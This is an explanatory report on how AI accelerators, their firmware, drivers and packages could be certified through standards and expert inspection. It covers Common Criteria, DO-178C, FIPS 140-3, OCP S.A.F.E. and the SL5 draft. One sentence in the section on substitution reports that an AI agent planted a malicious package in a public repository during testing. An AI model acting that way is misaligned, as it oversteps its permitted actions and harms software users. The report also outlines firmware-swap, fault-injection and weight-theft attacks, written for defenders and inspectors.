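# Certifying the hardware and software that AI depends on: expert inspection of complex components

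## What has to be trusted in AI hardware and software, and who certifies it

Certification by expert inspection is a way to decide whether to trust a product that its buyers cannot check themselves. One organisation publishes requirements, specialists examine the product against them, and the product receives a certificate if it passes. Aviation, nuclear power and telecoms have long used versions of this process. In AI, the products are the chips that train and run models, the software stored inside those chips, and the programs that send them work.

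Very few users of AI could check any of this, partly because the chips have so many parts. NVIDIA, the American company that designs many of the chips in AI data centres, says its Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors, up from 208 billion in the previous generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA also keeps details of its designs secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) investigated how the security features of an older NVIDIA chip, the H100, work. Even as researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, they had to piece the answer together from patents, a conference talk, the published parts of NVIDIA's software, and messages they intercepted between the software and the chip, and they still could not establish some details.

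### The layers of one AI server

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Often one company designs the chip and another manufactures it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, produces the Rubin GPU, and that each unit has two pieces of silicon and 288 gigabytes of memory. The designer has to trust the manufacturer in much the same way that the buyer has to trust the designer.

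The layers above the factory are easiest to follow on the H100, because Gu and colleagues mapped them. When an H100 starts, firmware (software stored in a device to start it and control its hardware) loads in a fixed order, and each piece must carry a valid digital signature before it runs. The checks begin with the root of trust, the small part of a device that holds its keys and checks the first code it runs. On some boards, the root of trust is partly outside the GPU, in a controller from another company, Microchip. That controller and a permanent program inside the GPU both check the firmware of a small security processor, which then checks the firmware of the processor that manages the rest of the chip. A unique identity key is burned into fuses in the silicon during manufacture, and only one engine on the chip can read it.

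The next component is the driver, the program through which the server's operating system communicates with the accelerator. NVIDIA has published the source code of the part that runs in the core of the operating system, but not of the CUDA user-mode driver, the part that applications use. The driver typically includes accelerator firmware, so a routine driver update can change what runs inside the chip. An AI framework such as PyTorch, a library in which developers write and train models, runs on top of the driver. Developers use the framework alongside packages, ready-made code that they download from public repositories, often without reading it.

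A server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and replace its firmware remotely, even when the main system is off. The controller is one of up to 30 components with updatable firmware in a typical server, according to Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security. Eclypsium's *securing your data center servers at the component level* also cites the US Government Accountability Office, which found that one large manufacturer had 65 direct suppliers and more than 200 behind those, with factories in 39 countries.

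Nobody can inspect all of that deeply, so a certification scheme has to pick out the critical components. *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, a set of principles for a proposed certification body, defines a component as critical if proven isolation techniques cannot protect users against its flaws. A related term, the trusted computing base, means all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold.

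What counts as critical therefore depends on how the machine isolates its work. Current accelerators do this mainly through confidential computing, which encrypts data moving between the processor and the accelerator and keeps the server's own operating system from reading it. The work runs inside a protected virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer within the server. The table applies the test to an H100 server that uses confidential computing.

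| Layer | Critical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Yes | It must hold the model and its data unencrypted in order to compute. |
| Root of trust | Yes | Every later check depends on it. |
| Accelerator firmware | Yes | It sets up the protection and handles the encryption keys. |
| Driver | Yes | It runs inside the protected virtual machine and negotiates the keys with the accelerator. |
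| AI framework and packages | Yes, if they run beside the model | Inside the protected virtual machine, nothing separates them from it. |
| Host operating system and management controller | Only for keeping the service running | By design they can stop the work but cannot read or alter it. |

The row on packages is awkward because a small package that a developer downloaded this morning can have as much access to the model as the chip does, and it has probably had far less scrutiny. An operator can make the package less critical by running it away from the model, which takes some effort but much less than inspecting it.

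The last row holds only if the isolation works. Gu and colleagues found that some of the bookkeeping data passing between the driver and the GPU was still unencrypted. They also read the H100's control registers from outside about 4.2 million times with the protection switched on. Nearly all the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values, and no public document explains what those registers do. Without confidential computing, the management controller is critical. Researchers warn that an attacker who takes over the controller could keep access to the server even after its owner reinstalls the operating system, according to InfoQ (2026).

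### Four problems that inspection has to find

Lawfare's *Trusted Hardware and Software*, an annotated bibliography, sorts trust problems by cause: an incompetent manufacturer, a manufacturer that wanted privileged access for itself, or a state that could interfere. Inspectors would find it more useful to ask where the flaw entered, because that determines what there is to examine.

The most common flaws are surely honest mistakes. NVIDIA's security researchers examined firmware that a supplier, American Megatrends, makes for a management controller widely used in data centres. They had only the finished program, not its source code. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* lists 18 vulnerabilities and nine working attacks. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone planted the vulnerabilities. Such mistakes are in the design or the code itself,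 so a competent person who reads it closely has a fair chance of finding them.

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody put into a product on purpose. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for officials to reach private data. A backdoor in the design is visible to an inspector who reads it, but whoever put it there has tried to hide it, often by making it look like an error. The inspector may never learn whether a weakness was deliberate. A serious one should fail the product either way, but intent matters a great deal for what happens to the vendor afterwards.

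A hardware trojan is a malicious alteration of a chip's circuit. Someone in the factory can make one that appears in none of the designer's documents, so an inspector has to examine the chips themselves to catch it. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a trojan aimed at AI chips. A dishonest factory, or a supplier of part of the design, alters the circuits that multiply and add so that they wear out too fast. The chip passes the designer's final tests, then starts to make errors once a customer is using it.

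The remaining problem is substitution, where experts inspect a sound product but the buyer gets a different one. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) is about devices that connect to the nervous system, but the attacks it lists apply equally to servers. Someone can swap a device for a lookalike in shipping or storage, or replace its firmware through an ordinary update. A software package can be substituted each time someone installs it. An AI agent has placed a malicious package in a public repository, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). More skilled inspection does not help against substitution, but proof that the running version is the same as the inspected one does.

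### Accidents and adversaries

Safety here means protection against accidental failure, while security means protection against someone trying to cause it. NVIDIA builds separate features into Rubin for each. An engine tests the hardware for faults without taking it out of service, and confidential computing protects data from people who would read or change it.

Accidental faults and deliberate attacks call for different evidence. Accidental faults occur more or less at random, so an engineer can run a component for a long time, count the failures and estimate how often they will happen. An attacker, however, can choose the input that causes a failure. If a circuit misbehaves only when it receives one particular value that only the attacker knows, a billion successful tests provide almost no evidence about whether the attack will work. The main argument for expert inspection, rather than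 relying on test results, is that someone has to understand the component well enough to ask what an attacker could make it do.

Accidents and security problems overlap. A circuit sabotaged to wear out early would look like an old chip to a data centre operator, and an honest mistake becomes a security problem when an attacker finds it.

### Who does what

Suppose a standard required expert inspection of an accelerator's firmware. A standards body writes the requirements, including how deep the inspection must go. An accreditation body then checks that the organisations doing the work are competent and independent, ideally before they see any product. A laboratory examines the firmware and reports its findings. A certification body uses the report to decide whether the firmware meets the requirements and, if it does, issues the certificate. The vendor, which makes the product, has to hand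 over the code and designs. The buyer relies on the certificate and has to check that the delivered machine matches it.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, but nobody should give final approval to their own work.

A standards body can also certify, and *Trustless Computing Paradigms* proposes one that would do both. The people who decide would know what each requirement was for, but they might be tempted to soften one that too many applicants fail. A certification body can run its own laboratory, but then it loses a second opinion on the findings. Buyers can also act as laboratories, though few have the staff for it. They have strong reason to be strict, since they would bear the loss. NVIDIA was in roughly that position when it examined American Megatrends' firmware, and the draft SL5 standard, a proposed set of security rules for AI companies, would have buyers test a sample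 of accelerators before accepting them.

Trust is hardest to establish when vendors evaluate their own products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain examined the Chinese company's products, and a separate oversight board reported on whether the centre was competent and independent. Lawfare summarises the board's 2019 report, which found that the centre was both, based on an independent audit. It adds that the arrangement was highly controversial. A vendor's laboratory can perhaps do honest work if outsiders watch it closely, but a certificate granted by the vendor is only a promise about itself. Accreditation bodies must also be independent of the laboratories and certification bodies they check, because otherwise their checks are worthless.

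Current AI hardware is closer to self-certified than its terminology suggests. Attestation is a signed statement by a device of which hardware it is and which code it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signatures on Blackwell systems trace back to the manufacturer's root of trust. Gu and colleagues found that, on the H100, the list of correct values used to check the statement also comes from NVIDIA. A successful check is good evidence that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product running firmware that NVIDIA released. It does not show whether anyone outside NVIDIA has inspected that firmware, which a certification body would have to establish.

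### Why AI raises the stakes

Most of this would be true of any large computer, but AI adds an unusually compact target for theft, the model's weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. The weights have to be readable in the accelerator, which is why *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) counts AI accelerators among the attractive targets for hardware attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes a published attack in which an attacker with physical access to the machine recovers a complete model from unencrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU.

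Sabotage is harder to notice than theft. According to the same survey, a trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model or plant a backdoor in it. The damage would be in the weights, so every copy of the model would carry it, even onto machines with uncompromised hardware, and replacing the bad chip would not repair the model.

Some proposals would have chips report their location or use to regulators or to the parties to a treaty. An ordinary customer wants the chip to be secure, but the owner of a reporting chip may want to defeat it and has physical access to it. CNAS concedes that existing commercial mechanisms of this sort do not usually protect against a well-funded attacker with such access. Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if both sides rely on a data centre, they need to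 be confident that no company in the supply chain, from NVIDIA and TSMC to the memory maker Micron, has introduced a vulnerability. It says that nobody yet knows what would give them that confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects chips that both run AI and verify it to have flaws that nobody can repair, unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips.

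How good an inspection has to be depends on which attackers it is meant to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, gives the most demanding answer in the AI field so far. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced in 2024. The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, which is also demanding, assumes a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars.

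Makers of commercial accelerators set a lower security goal. Thiergart and colleagues point out that these makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. An attacker with 1,000 people could spend 2,000 person-years looking for unintentional flaws in just two years, even without bribing an engineer or tampering with a shipment. Inspectors have one advantage, which is that the vendor can be required to show them its source code and designs. But it would be unwise to assume that an adversary with decades of access hasn't seen them too.

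## How a standard sets what is inspected and how deeply

A usable standard has to state which parts the inspectors examine, what the vendor must give them, and how much effort is enough. A rule that only required experts to inspect an accelerator's firmware would be too vague to enforce, because one laboratory could comply with an afternoon's reading and another with a year's work.

Existing standards mostly base the amount of effort on either the consequences of failure or the strength of the attacker the product should withstand. Aviation standards take the first approach, so software that could bring down an aircraft needs far more evidence than software that runs the seat-back screens. Computer security standards mainly take the second. The best known of these is the Common Criteria (2022), which government agencies from twelve countries contributed to and which is also published as the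 international standard ISO/IEC 15408.

### Aviation and the consequences of failure

Developers of aircraft software work to DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA issued in 2011. Safety engineers first work out how a software failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and use this to assign the software to one of five levels. Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must show have been met, such as having a test for every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

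| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as some extra work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

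Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. Most of its extra rigour comes from the independent checks and more thorough testing of the code. Suppose an accelerator starts its firmware only if the signature is valid, the version is recent enough and debugging is off. At Levels B and C, one successful start and one refusal might be enough to test that decision. At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can block the start on its own, which takes at least four tests.

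DO-254 applies the same five levels to aircraft electronics, with a much lighter process for hardware simple enough to test completely.

This approach would be somewhat hard to apply to AI. Aircraft engineers can trace a failure to its consequences because they know what each computer controls, but a chip vendor does not know whether a customer will use an accelerator to sort holiday photographs or to run a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal. The vendor would have to assume the worst use or certify different versions for different customers.

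The larger difficulty is that DO-178C deals with accidents, while aviation covers deliberate attacks in separate standards such as DO-326A. Level A work would still catch some crude backdoors, because developers have to account for any code that they can't trace to a requirement. It would be much less likely to catch a backdoor disguised as a slightly wrong implementation of a genuine requirement.

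### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

A vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate for the security processor in its accelerator often starts with a protection profile, a document that sets out what any product of a given type must do. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), from the evaluation laboratory atsec, lists the profile among five constructs that consumer groups and technical communities can use to express their security needs. A profile lists the threats, the assumptions about where the product will operate, the security functions it must have and the evidence the vendor must supply. A laboratory evaluates the profile itself, because an unclear profile would undermine every evaluation that relied on it.

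The vendor then writes a security target, which covers the same topics for one version of one product. A vendor can also write a security target without following any profile. In the security target, the vendor defines the target of evaluation, which is the part that the laboratory will examine. Everything else is the environment, about which the vendor may make assumptions, for example that no untrusted person can open the server.

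Next the vendor hands over its evidence. At the lowest level, this is little more than the product, its manuals and a description of its interfaces. Higher levels add design documents, test results, records of how the vendor controls changes, and eventually the source code. For a chip, the hardware description from which engineers generate the circuit takes the place of source code.

The laboratory checks the security target first and then the product. Its inspectors read the evidence, repeat some of the vendor's tests, run their own tests and look for ways to break in. The international agreement behind the Common Criteria includes a common methodology for this work, so that laboratories in Japan and Spain, for example, should reach similar verdicts. When the inspectors find a problem, the vendor usually gets a chance to fix it.

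Finally, the laboratory sends a technical report to the certification body, which reviews the reasoning and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certification body normally publishes a shorter report and the security target with the certificate. The certificate applies only to the evaluated version, so later firmware updates are not automatically covered.

### What the seven levels add

The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level is a fixed set of requirements for the vendor's evidence and the laboratory's work. The last column shows the attacker whose attacks the product must resist. Laboratories grade attackers by scoring the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack would require.

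| Level | What it adds | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Tests of the finished product against its specification, and a search for publicly known vulnerabilities | Basic |
| EAL2, structurally tested | An outline of the design, the vendor's own test results and checks on delivery | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and checks on security at the development site | Basic |
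| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code, a detailed design and checks on development tools | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | A more precise design notation, well-structured code and deeper tests | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy, and a map from all the security code to the design | High |
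| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and design, with the laboratory repeating all the vendor's tests | High |

The step from EAL3 to EAL4 matters most for expert inspection, because inspectors first get the source code at EAL4. Even then, the vendor only has to show how a sample of the code corresponds to the design. From EAL6 upward, the vendor must show this for all the security code.

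A higher EAL does not always mean a stronger assumed attacker. Evaluators assume a basic attacker at EAL1, EAL2 and EAL3, and they assume the same attacker at EAL7 as at EAL6. EAL7 provides greater confidence than EAL6 that the design is correct.

An EAL1 evaluation is so light that a laboratory should be able to complete it without the developer's help. The Common Criteria recommend it where the threats to security "are not viewed as serious", which rules it out for almost anything that holds valuable model weights.

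Vendors and profile authors can add requirements to a level or replace one with a stricter version if they justify the change, but they cannot remove any. Additions are common, partly because none of the seven levels, even EAL7, requires vendors to have a procedure for fixing flaws found later.

New profiles for accelerators should use the 2022 edition. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), certification schemes will not accept new evaluations under the previous edition after 31 December 2026, or new evaluations that rely on that edition's profiles after 31 December 2027. The seven levels look stable, since ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the second edition of the part that defines them, keeps all seven.

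### The European scheme and FIPS 140-3

EUCC, the European Union's scheme for certifying products under the Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and replaces separate national schemes. It keeps the evaluation method but sorts certificates into two levels by how thorough the vulnerability analysis was. "Substantial" covers resistance to basic attackers, and "high" covers everything above that. Products that received the vulnerability analysis of EAL4 and EAL7 therefore get the same label, so a careful buyer still has to read the details.

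The more useful changes concern what happens after a product is certified. An EUCC certificate lasts for at most five years unless the certification body renews it. Its holder must also have a process for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities, which none of the seven levels requires. Vendors cannot certify themselves, and at the "high" level a national authority issues the certificate or controls how another body issues it.

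FIPS 140-3, an American standard from 2019, applies only to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. A laboratory tests the module against a fixed set of requirements in eleven areas, rather than against security claims written by the vendor, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates the result. A module's overall level is the lowest that it achieves in any area.

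The standard has four levels, which differ most clearly in physical protection. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-grade components. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible traces. At Level 3, the module must also respond when someone opens a cover, typically by erasing its keys, and operators must identify themselves individually. Level 4 requires protection that detects intrusion from any direction and defences against attempts to disturb the module with abnormal voltages or temperatures.

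A fixed list makes FIPS certificates easy to compare but also limits what they cover. An accelerator could contain a validated encryption engine and still have firmware that copies the model to the wrong place before encrypting it.

### Requirements written for AI data centres

In the Open Compute Project (OCP), large data centre operators and their suppliers agree on hardware designs. Employees of buyers such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook and of vendors such as Intel and Broadcom contributed to the project's *Hardware Secure Boot*. *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes a model in which every device needs a root of trust that verifies its firmware at startup, keeps the firmware authentic during updates and restores it after corruption. Separate guidance from the project lists the threats its specifications address, both from attackers who can only send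 commands and from those with physical access, but it is not a list of requirements.

One such standard is S.O.L.I.D. 1.0, from January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which also promotes an evaluation service from the test company Keysight, explains how it works. All devices must meet requirements in nine categories, including firmware, cryptography and business processes. Accelerators must also meet a set of requirements for memory and another for the root of trust. Those sold as standalone machines must meet a third additional set, for the platform.

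Some of these requirements are demanding. Production firmware must carry signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Devices must refuse older firmware, even if correctly signed, so that an attacker cannot reinstall a version with a known flaw. The root of trust must measure the firmware and report the result for attestation. It must also resist side-channel attacks and fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip, for instance with a brief drop in voltage, to make it skip a check.

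S.O.L.I.D. specifies what a device must have, and a companion review programme, OCP S.A.F.E., determines how deeply it is inspected. Semiconductor Engineering describes the review's report as confirming compliance, while Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes the S.O.L.I.D. documents as self-declarations by vendors, which Tetrel checks during a broader assessment. Both companies sell this work and have a reason to make it sound thorough, so Tetrel's more modest description is probably safer. A device that misses a requirement does not automatically fail, because the reviewer can explain why it is still secure.

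The SL5 draft, the proposed rules for AI companies facing threats from the strongest states, assigns most of the work to the buyer. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue leaves blanks for details such as how often to carry out a task, and the draft fills in some of them.

The first hardware requirements apply to the AI company's purchase contract, which must specify a root of trust inside the accelerator, a unique identity from the factory, attestation, encrypted links between accelerators, and protection against tampering. The accelerator must also control access to its own memory, so that an attacker who has taken over the rest of the server cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that buyers have to negotiate these features during design, since nobody can add them to a finished chip.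 They also note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, so Blackwell would fall short of the draft.

Tamper protection has to cover the memory and the cores that do the calculations, as well as the part that stores the keys. Chip makers would also have to use anti-tamper measures during design and manufacture. Before accepting the accelerators, the buyer tests a sample to check that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Physical inspection takes place before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

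The draft gives no sample size, and the right one depends on what the buyer is looking for. If the designer left out a protection, every chip lacks it, so testing two or three would probably be enough. Tampering with individual chips is much harder to catch. If somebody has altered 1% of a large shipment, a random sample of ten has less than a 10% chance of including an altered chip. For a 95% chance, the buyer needs to sample about 300, or about 3,000 if only one chip in a thousand is altered. These figures assume that the tests would detect an altered chip, which is optimistic for a hardware trojan.

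Physical inspection has similar gaps. Thiergart and colleagues set no interval for the periodic checks, do not list the components to inspect and do not say how deeply the vendor must test its own product. Each organisation decides these things for itself. That is reasonable for a first draft, but two AI companies could both claim to meet the standard after doing very different amounts of work, and no outside certification body would decide between them.

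### One root of trust, five requirements

The differences are clearest on a single component, such as an accelerator's root of trust. The requirements in the table illustrate how each approach could apply to it.

| Approach | Requirement | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-254 | Meet Level A, because a failure would defeat every later check | Traces each requirement through design, code and tests, and confirms that the tests exercise every condition |
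| Common Criteria | Meet EAL4, with resistance to the strongest grade of attacker and a procedure for fixing flaws | Reads the code and circuit description, then tries to break the chip |
| FIPS 140-3 | Meet Level 3 for the module that holds the keys | Tests the module against the fixed list, including its response to tampering |
| S.O.L.I.D. | Measure firmware, refuse old versions, and resist side channels and fault injection | Reviews the vendor's declaration and judges whether any gap matters |
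| SL5 draft | Provide the features in the purchase contract | Tries unsigned firmware on a sample of chips, checks their attestations and examines some physically |

Suppose the code is correct, but a well-timed drop in voltage makes the processor skip the signature check. A Level A inspection would probably pass it, since the code does what it should. A Common Criteria laboratory would be expected to attempt the attack at the highest grade. Under FIPS 140-3 Level 3, the laboratory considers voltages outside the normal range, but it might not try a pulse short enough to work. S.O.L.I.D. requires a defence, although Tetrel explains that reviewers look for this kind of attack only in the widest of three scopes. The SL5 acceptance tests would miss the weakness, because the chip rejects unsigned firmware when its power supply is undisturbed.

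The ranking changes for a different flaw, such as code that accepts an old firmware version in one rare combination of settings. The systematic tests for Level A are quite likely to expose this flaw. A team of skilled attackers might also find it, but they choose where to look and may not try that combination.

Inspectors also need questions that no general standard would contain. When the security company NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips, it had to check, among other things, whether keys remained in memory after use and whether the defences against fault injection were sound. It also had to check that a chip in debugging mode could not present a certificate backed by the vendor's normal identity, which is a check that takes an understanding of the design to think of.

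A standard for AI hardware could combine the two approaches. The consequences of failure are a good basis for choosing which components to inspect, which is roughly how the test for a critical component works. The expected attacker is a better basis for deciding how hard the inspectors should try. The systematic tests from aviation would then be a minimum for any code small enough for them to be practical.

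### When the vendor draws the boundary

This effort is wasted if the inspectors examine the wrong thing. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor could put only the root of trust inside the evaluation boundary, leaving out the accelerator's main firmware, debugging port and driver. It could also assume that the server's operator is honest. The laboratory would do its work properly and the certificate would be accurate, but the vendor could still advertise an accelerator "with EAL5-certified security". Buyers could discover these exclusions and assumptions by reading the security target, but few do.

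The usual remedy is a shared protection profile, in which the standards body or a group of buyers decides what belongs inside the boundary. Every vendor then has to meet the same list, and buyers can compare the results. The Common Criteria now include a strict form, called exact conformance, in which an evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile it follows. The American scheme requires products to conform exactly to a profile it has approved.

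A shared profile can still assume a safer setting than the one in which the product is used. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002 under a profile that assumed a well-managed organisation without hostile users and required protection only against casual or accidental attempts to break in. Many companies then connected Windows 2000 to the internet, where it was exposed to deliberate attacks.

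A shared profile also tends to make inspection shallower, because many vendors have to be able to meet it at a price and on a schedule they will accept. The shared profile for network devices such as routers takes most of its evidence requirements from the bottom of the scale, and a laboratory can certify a router under it without reading the source code. A vendor that wants more scrutiny would get no credit for it on the certificate, because the Common Criteria do not allow vendors to add requirements to an assurance level while claiming exact conformance.

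Shared profiles can still require deep inspection. The standard European profile for smart-card chips requires EAL4 and resistance to the strongest grade of attacker. These chips are small, banks and governments buy them in enormous numbers, and several laboratories specialise in attacking them. A root of trust resembles a smart-card chip much more than a router, so a similarly demanding profile seems realistic for that part of an accelerator, though not yet for the whole accelerator with its drivers and libraries.

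Anyone writing an accelerator profile would soon have to choose which component must control memory isolation. Requiring the accelerator to control it, as the SL5 draft does, would exclude Blackwell, and buyers might ignore a certificate that such widely used chips could not get. Allowing the server's main processor to control it would make that processor a critical component too, so the profile would have to bring it inside the boundary. The worst option would be to allow the dependency and then assume that the processor is secure.

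## Expert inspection of code

Once a standard covers an accelerator's firmware, somebody has to read it. In data centres, the most established review programme for this is the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Before it began in 2023, many cloud companies hired their own outside experts to examine the devices they bought. Bryankel (2023) explains in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that Microsoft and Google wanted an alternative because vendors had to meet overlapping demands from different customers, and the findings usually stayed with the company that had arranged the audit. Under S.A.F.E., an approved company reviews the firmware once and the vendor can show the result to everyone.

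### A firmware review from threat model to retest

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the reviewer's side. The review starts with a threat model, a document that sets out who might attack the device and how. If the vendor already has one, the reviewers check that it is complete and matches the current design. Otherwise they write one themselves.

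The vendor gives the reviewers design documents (including internal ones), circuit schematics, data sheets, board layouts and access to its engineers. Keysight's *OCP SAFE security evaluation* also lists source code, the files produced in building the firmware and, for physical tests, sample devices with debugging access. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, earlier device assessments relied mostly on reverse engineering, and reviewers only occasionally looked at the code.

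The review then follows one of three scopes, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Scope | What the reviewers examine | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, code and architecture | The firmware's code and every interface that someone outside the chip can reach | A command that writes beyond the memory reserved for it |
| 2, trust boundaries | The barriers between processors and subsystems inside the device | A main processor that can read the security processor's keys |
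| 3, physical attack | Resistance to fault injection and side channels | A voltage pulse that makes the chip skip a signature check |

Much of Scope 1 consists of reading code and asking what a hostile input would do. Suppose an accelerator keeps its firmware in a separate memory chip. The startup code reads the firmware from that chip, checks its signature, then reads the firmware again to run it. Ordinary tests will pass because the memory chip normally returns the same thing both times. An attacker who controls the chip can supply the genuine firmware for the first reading and a malicious version for the second. An inspector who notices the two readings can recommend copying the firmware into the accelerator once, then checking and running that copy.

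Reviewers also examine how the firmware combines its cryptographic functions, since each function can be correct while the combination is insecure. In Scope 2, they look for places where engineers made different assumptions about which part of the device to trust. Kondziela and colleagues found one device in which the boundary between the main system and a new protected area was so unclear that an attacker in either could exploit the other. In a recent Scope 3 review, they injected faults into a device's main chip to get past its firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

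Reviewers seem to differ over how much laboratory work Scope 3 involves. IOActive says Scope 3 requires the physical hardware. Keysight says hands-on attacks are not the default, and reviewers can assess the defences through design documents, circuit descriptions and simulation where appropriate. A buyer who sees "Scope 3" should therefore find out whether anyone attacked a chip. A vendor can also choose different scopes within one device, such as Scope 3 for an accelerator's root of trust and Scope 2 for its other processors.

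Experts do the work mainly by hand. Keysight automates some vulnerability scanning, but experts still choose what to examine and decide whether a finding is real. They give the vendor a detailed private report with recommended repairs. The vendor chooses which problems to fix, and the reviewers retest the fixes. A first review usually takes between a few weeks and a couple of months, according to IOActive's *OCP Certified Assessor*. When NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, it found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out.

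An endorsement covers one product running one firmware version, so the vendor must have every production version reviewed to keep its claim current. Reviewers concentrate on what has changed since the last reviewed version. IOActive, which sells the service, forecasts that this will cut the code reading by 75–90%. Concentrating on changes carries some risk, because a new feature can make unchanged code unsafe, for example by exposing to attackers a function that only trusted code used before. IOActive says its reviewers look for such side effects.

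### What the public report leaves out

The public gets a short report, digitally signed by the reviewer. It identifies the vendor, the device and the exact firmware version, and gives a severity score for each remaining finding. There is no pass or fail, even against the requirements in S.O.L.I.D.

The short report gives the results after repairs and retesting, so a team that found 26 flaws and saw them all fixed could publish much the same report as a team that read the code carelessly and found none. Caliptra's developers avoided this problem by also publishing the full report, which is easier for an open-source project than for a company with secret designs.

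The vendor also picks the reviewer and can withhold the report. Kondziela and colleagues state that nothing from a review becomes public unless the vendor explicitly asks, and Atredis Partners, another reviewer, likewise waits for the vendor's final authorisation. A buyer who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the product was never reviewed or a review found serious problems. But the reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor did not supply enough information for a proper review.

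Published reports for accelerators seem rare. The Open Compute Project puts reports in a public repository and lists approved products on its online marketplace, but *OCP S.A.F.E* gives no total for accelerators or firmware versions. In 2023, Bryankel named early prototypes of published reports for AMD's Instinct MI300X and a storage drive from SK hynix. Caliptra has reports for three pieces of its firmware. AMI, formerly American Megatrends, announced reports for the community editions of its startup and management-controller firmware. The MI300X is the only accelerator among these products, and a 2023 report does not cover the firmware that an MI300X runs today.

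Buyers have more influence when they make review a condition of something the vendor needs. Microsoft signs the startup programs that other companies supply for servers and add-in cards, and many machines will not run unsigned ones. Microsoft announced in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) that most of these suppliers would need a yearly code audit by an approved specialist from October 2025. IOActive says that a Scope 1 S.A.F.E. review is the minimum. The rule gives vendors a good reason to submit to review, but it covers programs that run on the server's main processor during startup, not the separate firmware inside the accelerator.

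The quality of a review also depends on who is allowed to perform it. The Open Compute Project approves reviewers, starting with IOActive and two others, and its rules provide for probation and removal. Those sanctions matter because vendors pay the reviewers and can replace a strict one next time, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. IOActive also says that it helped write the requirements that reviewers must meet. Such expertise is hard to find elsewhere, but a standards body should not let the companies it supervises make the final decisions about how they are supervised.

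### Formal inspection meetings

S.A.F.E. lets reviewers set their own reading pace, though pace strongly affects what they find. Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, introduced a more controlled method in 1976. A trained moderator leads a team of about four, usually including the code's author and someone who will test it. Everyone studies the code alone before the meeting, where one person explains it in their own words while the others look for faults. They record each fault without trying to solve it, because debating the best repair can use up the whole session. The author makes the repairs afterwards, and the moderator checks them. If the author changes more than about 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

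In 1986 Fagan recommended that inspectors cover about 125 lines an hour in private study and 90, or at most 125, in the meeting. In an early trial at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-line program caught 82% of all the faults that anyone found in it. A later project at IBM in Britain reached 93%. These yields are impressive, but they count only faults that were eventually found. A security flaw that no ordinary user triggers could go uncounted for years.

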